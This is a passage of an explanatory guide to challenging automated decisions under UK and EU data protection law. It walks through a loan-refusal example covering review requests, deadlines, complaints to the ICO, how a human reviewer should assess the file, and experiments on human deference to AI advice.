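A refusal should come with instructions for requesting a review. In *Fully automated decision making AI systems* (2019), Binns and Gallo suggested that if a web page announces the result, it should also have a link or clear contact details for a member of staff who can intervene. The ICO's *Rights related to automated decision making including profiling*, a checklist that still follows the old Article 22, adds that organisations should know which staff are allowed to carry out reviews and change decisions.

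A lender that links only to its general help pages may leave the applicant talking to a call handler who can't change anything. The applicant can still request a review by emailing the data protection contact in the lender's privacy notice, because the law doesn't prescribe a form or a channel.

There is little direct evidence on how easily people find these routes. The ICO's *Recruitment rewired*, its March 2026 report on hiring, suggests that many rejected candidates have no route to find. It concluded that employers needed more safeguards than they seemed to have and had to tell candidates more about automation. An employer that believes its managers make every decision has no reason to put a review link in its rejection emails. The employers in the report had volunteered to talk to the regulator, so others may well be worse.

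Finding the right contact doesn't guarantee a quick correction. Computer Weekly's *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints* reports that the Home Office received 116,011 enquiries about its electronic visas between April and October 2025, and that about 70% concerned errors. One person's account showed an expired student visa for almost half a year. The visa scheme is a records system rather than an AI tool, but a missed payment recorded by mistake is the same kind of problem.

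### What to write

The rights to obtain human intervention, make representations and contest a decision are separate. Someone could send a missing document without asking for a review, or ask for a person to check a decision without claiming it is wrong. The ICO recognises that most people who challenge a decision use all three rights at once, and they can do so in one message. They don't need to use the legal terms, but doing so makes the lender less likely to treat the message as ordinary customer feedback.

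In version A, the applicant could write:

> Dear lending team,  
> On 9 March you refused my application for a loan of £8,000 (reference 4471). I understand that an automated system made this decision. I contest it and ask for a review by a person with the authority to change it. You told me my credit record shows a missed payment, but I made that payment on time, as the attached page of my bank statement shows. Please correct the record. I also attach my last three payslips. Please make sure the reviewer considers these documents, and keep my application open until the review is finished. If you believe a member of staff was meaningfully involved in the original decision, please tell me what that person looked at. Please send me the outcome, with reasons, within one month.

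The request to correct the record is worth including because the right to correction applies even if the lender replies that an officer made the decision. Asking about staff involvement would help the applicant argue that any involvement was token.

The letter doesn't include a request for a copy of all the applicant's data. An applicant who already knows about the missed payment can request the data separately, since combining the requests gives the lender a better excuse to take longer. An applicant who doesn't know why the system refused them is in a harder position. If they wait for their data before asking for a review, each step could take a month. It is usually better to ask for the review at once and add evidence when the data arrives.

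The lender can ask for proof of identity if it has reasonable doubts about who is writing. It will have less reason for doubt if the applicant writes from the account they used to apply. The review is normally free. The law sets no deadline for requesting one, but an early request is more likely to be useful.

### The one-month clock

The lender must respond without undue delay and within one month. If it receives the request on 10 March, it must answer by 10 April. The Law Society's *Can the deadline for a subject access request be extended?* confirms this way of counting for requests to see personal data, which have the same time limit.

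These dates assume that the last day isn't a weekend or public holiday, which would move the deadline to the next working day. For example, Mishcon de Reya's *DSAR time limits and an extra bank holiday* (2026) points out that Scotland got an extra public holiday on 15 June 2026 because its men's football team was at the World Cup. As a result, organisations across the UK had one more day to answer requests they received on 13, 14 or 15 May.

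The month is a maximum, so the lender shouldn't leave the request in a queue until April if a reviewer could compare one bank statement with one credit record on 12 March.

The lender can extend the deadline by two more months, to 10 June, if the complexity or number of the applicant's requests makes this necessary. It must tell the applicant about the extension and explain the reason by 10 April. It doesn't need permission to extend, as the Irish Data Protection Commission's *How long does an organisation have to respond to my access request?* notes of the equivalent EU rule.

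In the UK, the number of requests can justify extending the deadline only if they come from the same applicant. If the lender's system wrongly refuses 5,000 people and 600 of them ask for a review in the same week, the lender may be overwhelmed, but it can't extend the deadline for that reason because each person has made only one request. A single disputed payment is hardly complex enough to justify an extension either, so on these facts the lender should answer by 10 April.

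The UK's current text of *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016) also lists later events from which the time limit can run. If the lender has good reason to ask for proof of identity and the applicant sends it on 17 March, the answer is due on 17 April, or 17 June with an extension. The EU's version counts from receipt of the request and doesn't list later starting points.

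It is less clear what the organisation must finish by the deadline. The article requires it to provide "information on action taken" within the month, whereas the ICO says it must *act* on the request by then. If the lender writes on 10 April that it has passed the case to its review team, that might just satisfy a generous reading of the article, but it would hardly satisfy the ICO, since nobody has reviewed the case.

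### Does the decision stand in the meantime?

A decision usually stays in force while someone reviews it. Neither the EU's Article 22 nor the UK's new articles require an organisation to suspend it. This makes little difference to someone refused a loan, because suspending the refusal wouldn't give them the money. It matters much more to a driver whose account an app has blocked or a tenant whose benefit has stopped.

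The ICO comes closest to the subject in its list of what organisations should consider when designing their process, which includes how far people will be able to reverse or reduce a decision's effects within a certain time. The ICO doesn't say that an organisation should pause a decision that will soon do irreversible harm, or review it within days, but that would be a reasonable conclusion.

Someone who disputes the accuracy of their data has a separate right, under Article 18 of the GDPR, to ask the organisation to restrict its use of the data while it checks. The lender would then generally have to stop relying on the missed payment in new decisions, such as whether to cut the applicant's overdraft, but the original refusal would still stand.

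People can also ask the lender to keep their application open during the review. Keeping it open for a month costs the lender very little, and it saves the applicant from starting again if the review succeeds.

### Faster and slower clocks

Other laws set quite different limits. The table applies each of them to a request received on 10 March.

| Route | Answer due | Latest date if extended |
|---|---|---|
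| UK and EU data protection law | 10 April | 10 June |
| Platform Work Directive | 24 March | No extension |
| California, appeal to a human | 24 April | 8 June |
| US health insurance, urgent appeal | 13 March | No extension |

The applicant in version A may need the money for a car repair, and by 10 June they will probably have borrowed it elsewhere. If the other loan's interest rate is ten percentage points higher, they will pay about £67 a month more in interest on £8,000, and they will keep paying it after the review ends. A rejected job candidate can lose more, because the employer may have filled the post before the first deadline, and a successful review would then come too late to get them that job.

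Under the Platform Work Directive, an app company must give a worker a reasoned written reply within two weeks of a request for review, according to the text on EUR-Lex. A driver who normally earns €600 a week could lose €1,200 in that time, compared with about €2,600 over the month allowed by the GDPR. The company must also correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it, so the correction can be due before the reply. If the app suspends a driver on 1 June and the driver asks for a review on 10 June, the reply isn't due until 24 June, but the company should have corrected an unlawful suspension by 15 June.

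The directive also lets workers' representatives request the review. It requires member states to protect workers from retaliation for complaining, which matters when they still depend on the same app for work.

The California dates in the table come from the state's general timetable for privacy requests, which appears to also cover appeals to a human reviewer. A business has 45 days, and another 45 if it explains the delay. A landlord is unlikely to keep a flat empty for that long, so an applicant rejected by a screening tool may win the appeal and still not get the flat.

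Urgent health insurance appeals in the United States are much quicker because delay can do permanent harm. Most private health plans must decide them as soon as the patient's condition requires, and always within 72 hours. Non-urgent appeals about treatment that hasn't started can take 30 days. If a plan wants to cut short a course of treatment it has already approved, it must generally give the patient time to appeal first. The GDPR lacks this protection during a review. The US rules apply whether or not an AI system took part in the decision.

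### When the organisation says no

An organisation can refuse a request, or charge a reasonable fee for dealing with it, if it can show that the request is manifestly unfounded or excessive. Repetition can make a request excessive, but someone who writes again with new evidence has a good argument that the second request isn't repetitive.

The lender may also reply that the safeguards don't apply, because a person was meaningfully involved or because the decision wasn't significant. This is probably the refusal applicants should question most closely. The lender may instead say that it cannot identify the person asking, but it would have to demonstrate this.

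If the lender takes no action on the request, it must give its reasons within the same time limit and tell the applicant that they can complain to the regulator or go to court. A lender that carries out a genuine review has done what the applicant asked, even if it upholds the loan refusal.

### Complaining to the organisation

Since 19 June 2026, every controller in the UK has had to run a data protection complaints process. Linklaters' *UK updates to privacy notices* finds no apparent exemption for small businesses. Under the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, the controller must make complaining easy, for example with an electronic form, and acknowledge each complaint within 30 days. It must then make appropriate enquiries, keep the person informed and tell them the outcome, all without undue delay.

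The complaint has to be that the organisation broke data protection law, for example by missing the 10 April deadline or by carrying out a review without anyone opening the file. Disappointment with the result would not be enough alone.

An organisation has 30 days to acknowledge a complaint, but the Act sets no fixed deadline for the outcome. The ICO's *What do we do when we receive a complaint?* (2026) explains that the 30 days start the day after the complaint arrives, and that an automatic email can serve as the acknowledgement. The duty to investigate begins as soon as the organisation receives the complaint, so it can't wait until the 30 days are up. The ICO also suggests asking people what outcome they want, such as an apology or a changed decision, so including this in the complaint saves time.

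Suppose the applicant hears nothing by 10 April and complains on 13 April. The lender could lawfully wait until 13 May to acknowledge the complaint, although it would have to start looking into the matter before then. The applicant would by then have waited two months and received only an acknowledgement. They can limit the delay by complaining about the lending decision in the same letter. That starts the eight-week period for financial complaints, so they could go to the Financial Ombudsman Service from 8 June even if the data protection complaint had made no progress.

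### Complaining to the regulator

People don't legally have to use the organisation's process before going to the regulator. But the ICO (2026) has told organisations that it will ask people to do so in most cases, so going straight to the ICO is likely to waste time.

The regulator, the ICO, has to investigate a complaint "to the extent appropriate" and tell the person the outcome. Its *Data protection framework* sets out how it decides what is appropriate. The ICO is more likely to look closely if the problem causes a high level of harm, affects many people or people who need extra support, or falls within its strategic priorities. It also considers whether people had any real choice about giving the organisation their data. It is less likely to look closely if the organisation already seems to be dealing with the matter. It records some of the remaining complaints "for information purposes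 only" and makes no further enquiries about them.

If the ICO takes up a complaint, a case officer can ask both sides for information and tell the organisation to do more, such as correct inaccurate data. Someone who disagrees with the outcome can ask for a review, and a reviewing officer should reply within 30 calendar days.

The ICO may well just record a complaint about a single overdue review of an £8,000 loan. The complaint would be stronger if the applicant could show that the lender offers no human review at all, because that affects everyone its system refuses. The applicant should also describe any harm in detail, such as the cost of borrowing elsewhere, since the ICO may just record a complaint that lacks the information it needs.

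A logged complaint can still contribute to a later review of the organisation. If the ICO receives 12 complaints about an organisation within a month, it carries out a short review of what it knows about that organisation. The review may lead to guidance, monitoring or stronger action, which might help future applicants, but the ICO does not reopen the cases it has already closed and logged.

#### The dispute over triage

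In June 2026 the campaign groups Good Law Project and Open Rights Group threatened to take the ICO to court over this approach. The Good Law Project's *We’re challenging the ICO for ignoring thousands of data complaints* (2026) said the regulator had received nearly 40,000 complaints in the previous year and issued two fines. The groups argued that sorting a complaint is not the same as investigating it. They said people whose complaints the ICO shelved would have to put up with the breach or risk an expensive court case.

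The ICO told the groups that its initial screening legally counts as an investigation and that it has "exclusive discretion" over its resources. A spokesperson told Computer Weekly that complaints were at a record high, that the ICO had to focus on those with the greatest risk of harm, and that it had consulted the public on the framework beforehand.

The number of fines is weak evidence either way. A fine does nothing for the loan applicant, who would be helped more by a letter telling the lender to carry out the review. The share of complaints that the ICO logs without asking the organisation anything would be a more useful figure, but according to the campaigners' legal letter, the ICO's impact assessment did not estimate it.

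The critics seem to have the better legal argument about complaints that the ICO merely files. The words "to the extent appropriate" clearly allow it to spend more time on some cases than on others. But Erdos (2025), in *Cause for complaint*, an analysis of the proposed framework, points out that the courts apply an objective test of what is appropriate and ordinarily expect the ICO at least to "reach and express a view" on how likely it is that someone broke the law. A record kept for information need not contain one. The claim of exclusive discretion therefore looks too broad, though the campaigners had only threatened legal action at that point.

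MLex's *Data complaints affecting children, large groups prioritized in new UK framework* (2026) reports that the ICO published an updated framework on 28 July, after respondents to its consultation asked for clearer criteria. Under the update, the ICO can still log complaints without making further enquiries.

The shortage of resources is real, whatever its legal relevance. The ICO received 39,721 complaints in 2023/24 and 42,881 in 2024/25, a rise of about 8%. It aims to assess and respond to 80% of complaints within 90 days, but managed 30% in 2024/25, down from 84.8% the year before, according to Decision Marketing's *Complaints to the ICO soar as performance takes a hit*. That fall is much larger than the rise in complaints alone would explain, and the ICO blamed unfilled vacancies as well as demand. Civil Service World's *ICO warns of growing backlog and insufficient funds* (2026) reported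 that the ICO was still warning of a growing backlog in August 2026. The Information Commission inherited that backlog a month later.

If the loan applicant went to the regulator on 8 June and the regulator took 90 days to answer, the answer would arrive on 6 September, almost six months after the original request.

### Going to court

The applicant can sue the lender without going to the regulator first. A court can order the lender to comply with data protection law, which here would mean carrying out the review. It can also award compensation for damage, but it would not normally order the lender to make the loan. The cost and risk of suing over £8,000 of credit will put most people off, and they can use the ombudsman for free.

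A court case makes more sense when the loss is large or many people have the same complaint. For example, the drivers who challenged Uber's deactivations in Amsterdam had lost access to their work on the app.

If the UK regulator gives someone no news of their complaint's progress or outcome for three months, they can also ask a tribunal to order it to deal with the complaint. The EU's GDPR allows a similar court action against a national authority. These cases are mainly a way to make the regulator act, and winning one in the UK doesn't establish that the lender did anything wrong.

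## What does the reviewer consider, and what can change?

A reviewer at the lender receives the request in version A on 12 March, with a page of the applicant's bank statement and three payslips. The system refused the application three days earlier, and the reviewer is the first person at the lender to read it.

### The file

In its draft guidance, the ICO says that organisations should give the reviewer all the relevant data and "original facts" that the system used. The reviewer should also consider any new evidence from the person affected. For this loan, a full file would contain:

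| Item | In the loan case | What it helps the reviewer check |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | Application form and any documents sent with it | Whether the data match what happened |
| Data the system used | Credit record showing a missed payment | What the system treated as true |
| Output | 540, against a cut-off of 580 | How far short the applicant fell |
| Main factors | Missed payment, worth 32 points | Where to look first |
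| Measure of uncertainty, if there is one | A likely range around 540 | How much weight the score deserves |
| Lending policy | When staff may lend below 580 | Whether the system followed the lender's rules |
| The applicant's evidence | Bank statement page, three payslips | What the system never saw |

The lending policy isn't on the ICO's list, but without it the reviewer can't tell whether the system did what the lender intended.

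A reviewer who gets only the score can't review the decision. If ten applicants each scored 540, one of them because of a false entry, the reviewer has no way to tell which applicant's record is wrong.

A measure of uncertainty sometimes helps. If the likely range is 525 to 555, all of it lies below the cut-off. If it is 490 to 590, the applicant could belong on either side, and the reviewer should rely more on the other evidence. The ICO's older AI guidance says that low confidence in an output calls for more human input. But the reviewer wouldn't discover the wrongly recorded missed payment from the range, because the system assumes the credit record is true when it calculates the range.

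### What may have gone wrong

Wrong data are often the easiest error to find, because the reviewer can check the main factors against documents or ask the person. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (AP), gives examples. A system may treat a huge sum as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or draw the wrong conclusion from an address field that is empty because the address is protected. The AP asks organisations whether their reviewers can disregard, add to or correct the system's data. A reviewer who sees the misplaced comma but can't correct it may have to send the case back with the error still in it.

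The rule can also be wrong even when the data is right. Suppose the lender's policy is to ignore missed payments under £20, but the programmer left that exception out. The reviewer would find this by working through the policy by hand and getting a different answer. That is fairly easy with a short set of if-then rules. It is much harder with a machine-learning model, which finds patterns in past cases, because there may be no written rule to compare it with.

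The ICO tells organisations to expect that many challenges to machine-learning decisions could succeed, for two reasons in particular. One is that the person may be an outlier, such as the diver with two paydays a year. To find this error, the reviewer can ask what the factor that lowered the score usually indicates, and whether it indicates the same thing here. A confidence score may help, but a model can assign high confidence to a wrong prediction about someone unlike anyone in its training data.

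The other is that someone may be treated badly because of how the system was designed. The ICO's example is a model that sorts people into age bands such as 20 to 39, where narrower bands might have produced quite different predictions. A reviewer could test this by rerunning a 39-year-old's application with the age changed to 40. If the score rises by 25 points, the band explains the difference, since turning 40 doesn't make anyone that much more reliable. The reviewer can't rebuild the model, but can give the score less weight in this case and report the problem to the people who maintain it.

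Some factors are objectionable even when they predict well. The Article 29 Working Party imagined a credit card company that cuts a customer's limit because of how other people in the area who use the same shops behave. The customer's file could be accurate and the system could be working as designed, so the reviewer would have to question whether the company should use other people's behaviour at all. Most reviewers probably have no authority to decide that.

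### A fresh decision or an error check?

In an *error check*, the reviewer asks whether the data were right and the system worked as intended, and lets the refusal stand if so. A reviewer making a *fresh decision* considers everything now in the file and decides whether the lender should make this loan.

The choice matters to our applicant. An error check would correct the missed payment and raise the score to 572, which is still below 580. The reviewer would have no reason to open the payslips.

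The European guidelines, from the Article 29 Working Party, lean towards a fresh decision. They call for a "thorough assessment of all the relevant data", including any new information the person provides. The ICO's draft also tells reviewers to consider new evidence, which would be of little use if they could only look for faults in the old decision. But neither text expressly requires the reviewer to start again. The law firm Shoosmiths treats it as an open question whether a human must remake the decision or whether rerunning the system with inputs a human has checked would be enough.

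Rerunning the system doesn't seem to be enough on its own, because the result is still automated even if someone has checked the inputs. If the lender corrected the record and the system then refused the loan at 572, that would be a new solely automated decision, and the applicant could ask for a human to review it too. The ICO's draft also says the reviewer should assess any reconsideration before the organisation applies it. So a person should at least look at the 572 and decide what follows from it.

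EU consumer credit law is clearer. Under Article 18 of *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), a borrower can request a review of both the creditworthiness assessment and the decision on whether to lend. Correcting the score deals only with the assessment. The same article describes the right to a review as a right to "human assessment" and bars lenders from assessing people on their credit history alone.

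This right applies whenever the assessment *involves* automated processing of personal data, so it should also cover version B. National rules under the directive were due to apply from 20 November 2026, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2023). They don't cover mortgages or loans above €100,000, and they don't apply in the UK.

There are good arguments for only checking for errors. Reviewers who decide afresh bring their own biases, and two reviewers may treat similar applicants differently. Where the law sets a fixed condition, such as a minimum age for a pension, a reviewer has little to decide once the date of birth is right. For loans and jobs, though, an error check alone would not help anyone whose data are accurate but misleading. It is probably sensible to check for errors first and then decide afresh.

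The rules don't specify how much weight the reviewer should give the original result, or whether the reviewer should use the facts as they stood on 9 March or as they stand now. The choice of date could change the outcome for someone who has gained or lost a job since the refusal. The rules also don't specify whether a review can leave the person worse off. A driver might hesitate to challenge a week's suspension if the reviewer could make it permanent, though the risk hardly matters to someone who has already been refused a loan. Organisations should tell people whether a review can make the outcome worse before they ask for one.

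### Who reviews, and with what tools?

In version A, no person made the first decision, so any reviewer at the lender will be seeing the case for the first time. In version B, or when someone asks for a review of a human decision, the lender has to decide whether the officer who made the decision can also review it.

Under the ICO's draft, the reviewer need only be "suitably qualified", and in earlier guidance the ICO and the Turing suggested involving the original decision-maker. By contrast, under American rules for employers' health plans, the person who decides an appeal can't be the one who refused the claim or that person's subordinate, and must not defer to the first decision. The American approach seems better. The first officer can still write down what they did and why, and someone else can decide whether it was right.

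A reviewer who has never seen a case before may still not be free to judge it if they have the same incentives as the people behind the original decision. In one of the AP's examples, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells both its reviewers and the designers of its algorithm not to decide in policyholders' favour too often. The ICO's AI guidance says that reviewers need to be confident that the organisation won't penalise them for overriding the system.

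The UK articles require human intervention but don't specify whether the human may use AI. By comparison, the EU's Digital Services Act bars platforms from deciding complaints *solely* by automated means, which implies that staff may use automated help. Verfassungsblog (2025), a blog on constitutional law, discusses whether a human's mere presence in such a process makes anyone accountable or is largely symbolic.

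The answer depends on what the reviewer uses the AI for. A language model could search 40 pages of bank statements for one payment, and the reviewer could then open the right page and check it. That saves time and leaves the judgement with the reviewer. If the model instead reads the whole file and recommends refusal, the reviewer is in the same position as the officer in version B, with a machine's answer on the screen and a reason to accept it. A second model that relies on the same credit record may also repeat the first model's mistake.

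### The loan, reviewed

The reviewer starts with the payment recorded as missed, because it lowered the applicant's score by 32 points. The bank statement shows the money leaving the account on the due date. A single page is easy to fake, so the reviewer also asks the company that should have received the payment, which confirms that it did. The reviewer corrects the record and recalculates the score, which is now 572.

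The policy lets reviewers lend to an applicant who scores below 580 if the applicant can clearly afford the repayments. The payslips show take-home pay of £2,000 a month. Rent takes £1,050, and other essential spending and debts take £700, so the applicant has £250 left. Repaying £8,000 over three years at 12% interest would cost about £266 a month, which is about £16 more than the applicant has left. A £5,000 loan on the same terms would cost about £166 a month.

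The ICO says organisations should keep a record of how the human reviewed the decision. Under its AI guidance, the record should also show whether the person asked for human intervention, gave their views or contested the decision, and whether the organisation changed it as a result. The reviewer might write:

> I reviewed application 4471 on 16 March. The applicant contests the refusal of 9 March, asks for a human review and says the missed payment is an error. I read the application, credit record, bank statement page and payslips. The creditor confirmed on 13 March that the payment arrived on time. I corrected the record, told the credit reference agency and reran the score, which rose from 540 to 572. I can lend to applicants who score below 580, but £8,000 would cost £266 a month and the applicant has £250 left after rent (£1,050) and other commitments (£700). I propose to refuse £8,000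 and offer £5,000 at £166 a month. I have asked the applicant to comment on these figures by 30 March, before I decide. I have recorded the error as wrong data reported by the creditor.

The reviewer asks the applicant for comments because the reviewer has a new reason for refusing. The system refused because of the missed payment, so the applicant has had no reason to mention the rent. A partner may pay half of it, in which case the applicant would have £775 a month to spare and the reviewer could approve the full £8,000.

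If the reviewer still refuses the full amount, the applicant probably can't use the same UK safeguards to demand another review, because a person has now made the decision. The next step would be to complain to the lender and then to the ombudsman.

A good review can therefore end in a full loan, a smaller one or another refusal. The preamble to the EU credit directive, in the Council of the EU's text, says that a review should not necessarily lead to credit. The directive also forbids lending unless the borrower is likely to repay, so a reviewer can't approve a loan just to make up for the lender's mistake. Even if the lender refuses again, the applicant has a corrected record, which should help with the next application.

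### When the data are right

Now suppose the applicant is the diver, who earns £36,000 a year after tax in two payments of £18,000, and who also scored 540. Every entry in the record is accurate. The system checked the last three months of income and found none, which for most people would mean they had lost their job.

Rerunning the system would give 540 again, and an error check would probably end there. A reviewer making a fresh decision would ask why no wages had arrived, then request two years of bank statements. These show four payments of £18,000, all on time, and a balance that never fell below £3,000. The diver's income averages £3,000 a month, so with rent of £1,000 the repayments of £266 look affordable. The reviewer approves the loan and records that the three-month window led to the wrong result. The two errors that the ICO singles out overlap in this case, because the designers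 chose a window that works badly for people with unusual pay.

The ICO notes that a reviewer who looks into someone's circumstances may need more personal data than the system did, and the AP warns that people may find requests for it unwelcome. The reviewer should ask the diver for statements showing the wages, and doesn't need a full account of the diver's life.

EU lenders face a further limit when the unusual circumstance is an illness, because the directive bars them from using health data to assess creditworthiness. If a borrower missed payments during cancer treatment, the reviewer may be unable to consider the reason, even though the rule exists to protect people like them. The borrower can still show that they are earning again.

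### When reviews keep changing decisions

The last line of the reviewer's note, on the type of error, mainly helps other applicants. Suppose the lender refuses 2,000 people in three months, 60 of them ask for a review, and reviewers change 24 of the decisions. That alone suggests something is wrong, and the ICO says regular changes may indicate a problem with the system. But the number of changes doesn't show where the problem is. If the notes show that 18 of the 24 involved missed payments reported by the same company, the lender knows to check the data from that company.

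It should then search the other 1,940 refusals for entries from that company. The ICO's guidance doesn't explicitly include this step, but those applicants may have been refused loans for the same reason and never asked for a review.

Outliers need a different remedy. The ICO suggests adding the corrected decisions to fresh training data, collecting more or better data, or changing which factors the model uses. Adding corrected decisions is less simple for a lender, because a credit model is trained on whether people repaid, and the reviewer's approval doesn't show that the diver will. But approval does give the diver the chance to repay, so in three years the lender will have a result to learn from, which it wouldn't have if it refused everyone like the diver.

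The ICO says the organisation must act immediately if the mistakes are grave or frequent, and suspend the system if necessary, but it gives no threshold. The lender might not need to suspend the whole system. It could stop the automatic refusals that depend on the unreliable company's entries, send those applications to staff, and let the system keep approving people who score well above 580.

A low number of reversals doesn't prove that a system works well, since people may not know they can ask for a review, or reviewers may be missing errors. The EDPS (2025) warns organisations not to assume that humans will always detect a system's anomalies. The lender should therefore also have someone check a random sample of unchallenged refusals, perhaps 50 a month, against the original documents.

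## Do reviewers defer to the system in experiments?

Researchers can test whether people catch a system's mistakes by planting some. They might give people 20 loan applications with a recommendation on each, make four of the recommendations wrong, and count how many of those four each person accepts. A lender can't easily run the same test on last month's refusals, because it doesn't know which were mistakes.

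The results vary widely. In some experiments people copied a biased system almost exactly, and in others they nearly ignored a system even though following it would have earned them money.

### What an agreement rate hides

Suppose a system makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 50 of them wrong. Two reviewers each check all 1,000 and override 30. Reviewer A reads the files, and all 30 overrides correct errors, so 20 wrong decisions remain. Reviewer B picks 30 decisions at random. Only one decision in 20 is wrong, so B will on average correct one or two errors and reverse 28 or 29 decisions that were right. That leaves about 77 wrong decisions, more than the 50 there would be with no reviewer.

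| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | No reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the system | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 20 of 50 (40%) | about 48.5 of 50 (97%) | 50 of 50 |
| Right outputs overridden | 0 of 950 | about 28.5 of 950 (3%) | 0 of 950 |
| Wrong decisions at the end | 20 | about 77 | 50 |

Both reviewers agree with the system 97% of the time, so an employer deciding which one to keep has to compare them on the two middle rows. *Following wrong advice* means accepting an output that is wrong, and *rejecting right advice* means overriding one that is right. Reviewer B accepts 97% of the wrong outputs and 97% of the right ones, so B's overrides have nothing to do with whether the system made a mistake.

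If the system's error rate is known, the agreement rate can show the minimum number of errors a reviewer let through. For example, if a system makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases and a reviewer agrees with it 99% of the time, the reviewer overrides it only 10 times and lets at least 40 errors through.

Following wrong advice is also called an error of *commission*. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a software security paper that reviews the research on people, contrasts it with an error of *omission*, in which someone misses a problem because the system didn't flag it. A loan officer makes the first error by refusing a loan because the system wrongly reported a missed payment, and the second by overlooking a forged payslip because the fraud filter raised no alarm.

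A good experiment also has to show what people would have done without the advice. Suppose 60 of 100 loan officers refuse a loan after seeing a wrong score, and 25 of another 100 refuse the same loan without a score. The score probably changed about 35 decisions, because about 25 of the 60 officers would have wrongly refused the loan anyway. Researchers can use a comparison group like this one, or ask people for an answer before and after they see the advice.

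Deference can also be sensible. If a reviewer working alone is right 80% of the time and the system is right 95% of the time, a reviewer who always follows the system will make 50 mistakes in 1,000 decisions instead of 200. A reviewer can improve on the system's decisions only if they can sometimes tell its correct outputs from its incorrect ones.

### Hiring and lending

The experiment closest to our loan case is in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in the summer of 2023.

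The researchers needed applicants whose performance they could measure, so they had 528 people add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. Each professional then saw 12 pairs of these people and picked one from each pair to hire or lend to. The professionals' pay depended on how well one of the people they picked had done at the sums or how much that person had paid back.

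About a third of the professionals had no AI advice. Another third had a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest had a "generic" system that used both, strongly favouring men and somewhat favouring Germans. The researchers told people which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals mostly disregarded the system's advice. Even when it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They were no more likely to follow the fair system than the generic one. They also earned no more than the professionals without advice, although most of them would have earned significantly more by always following it. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed *algorithm aversion*, a reluctance to take a computer's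 advice, rather than automation bias.

Even so, the advice had an effect. Professionals deciding alone tended to favour women. Those with the fair system showed no such tendency, and those with the generic system favoured men. If a system changes only five choices in 100, but always in favour of men, a large employer will still turn away a lot of women.

The Joint Research Centre's own summaries emphasise different parts of the result. EU Policy Lab (2024) reported that overseers "largely ignored AI advice". EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reported that overseers were just as likely to follow a system whether or not it was programmed for fairness. Both statements are accurate, but someone who read only the later one might think that professionals deferred to a biased system.

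In a hiring experiment in the United States, participants came much closer to obeying the system. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, showed online participants a job description and five CVs, and gave them four minutes to choose three candidates for interview. Four of the candidates were qualified, and the researchers had matched their CVs for quality. Two of these four were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the group. The fifth was plainly unqualified. The analysis covered 528 people and 1,526 of these choices.

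Without AI advice, people chose white and non-white candidates at similar rates. For high-status jobs, they picked mostly white candidates about 90% of the time when a simulated AI recommended only the white candidates, and about 9% of the time when it recommended only the non-white candidates. When the AI's bias was milder, sometimes copied from a real language model, people's rate of bias was close to the AI's, and the difference was not statistically significant.

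Carelessness doesn't seem to explain this, because the researchers excluded the 15% of trials in which someone chose the unqualified candidate. People who rated the AI's recommendations as poor were still about 45% less likely to prefer white candidates for high-status jobs when it recommended only non-white candidates. An employer that asks its managers whether they trust the scores will therefore learn rather little about whether they follow them.

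The two experiments used different measures, so 55% and 90% aren't directly comparable, but the gap is large enough to need explaining. I suspect the main reason is that the American participants had less to base their choice on besides the recommendation. They were choosing between four equally good CVs, so the recommendation was often the only thing that separated the candidates. They were also paid the same whomever they chose, and they didn't know the experiment was about bias. The European professionals had stated their own preferences just before they started, could see how the applicants differed, and knew how the system treated gender and nationality.

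If this is right, reviewers defer most when the file gives them no strong reason to decide either way. That would be worrying in recruitment, where many applicants look alike on paper, although it would do less harm where the candidates really are equally good and the system has no consistent bias.

### Doctors checking a chatbot

Medical experiments can use cases with right answers, which makes wrong advice easier to identify. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial held in Pakistan between June and August 2025. The 44 doctors in the trial had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors received its normal recommendations. For the other half, the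 researchers deliberately put errors in the recommendations for three of the six cases.

Participants could choose whether to consult the recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. Doctors offered sound advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 73.3% for those offered flawed advice. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. Since only half of the cases contained errors, the gap on those cases was probably closer to twice that.

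The trial shows that doctors do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but it had no group without AI. The doctors may have found some of the cases hard anyway, and part of the gap may reflect the lack of good advice rather than harm from bad advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, describes a simulation with 223 health professionals. Correct AI support made them far more likely to be right, and incorrect support pushed their accuracy significantly below where it had started, so wrong advice does seem to cause harm itself.

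In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathologists estimated what percentage of the cells in a sample were tumour cells, then saw an AI's estimate and could revise their own. An estimate counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. The pathologists switched to the AI's side of that threshold in 67 of 560 assessments (12%). They were right to switch 29 times and wrong 38 times, so on this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good.

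The study reports a 7% rate of automation bias (38 of 560 assessments). This is a fair measure of how often it happened, but it understates how persuasive wrong advice was, because the 560 include assessments in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. If the AI had been wrong in 140 of them, for instance, its wrong advice would have misled reviewers 27% of the time.

### From cockpits to courts

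The research began with pilots. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had people perform a simulated flight task, some of them with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended what to do. The computer was very reliable but not perfect. People without it monitored the instruments better, because those who had it missed events that it did not report. Those with the computer also followed its recommendations when these contradicted both their training and other instruments that were always right.

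The participants had the conflicting evidence on the panel in front of them. A loan officer with the bank statement in the file is in much the same position, but has to open the statement to see the evidence.

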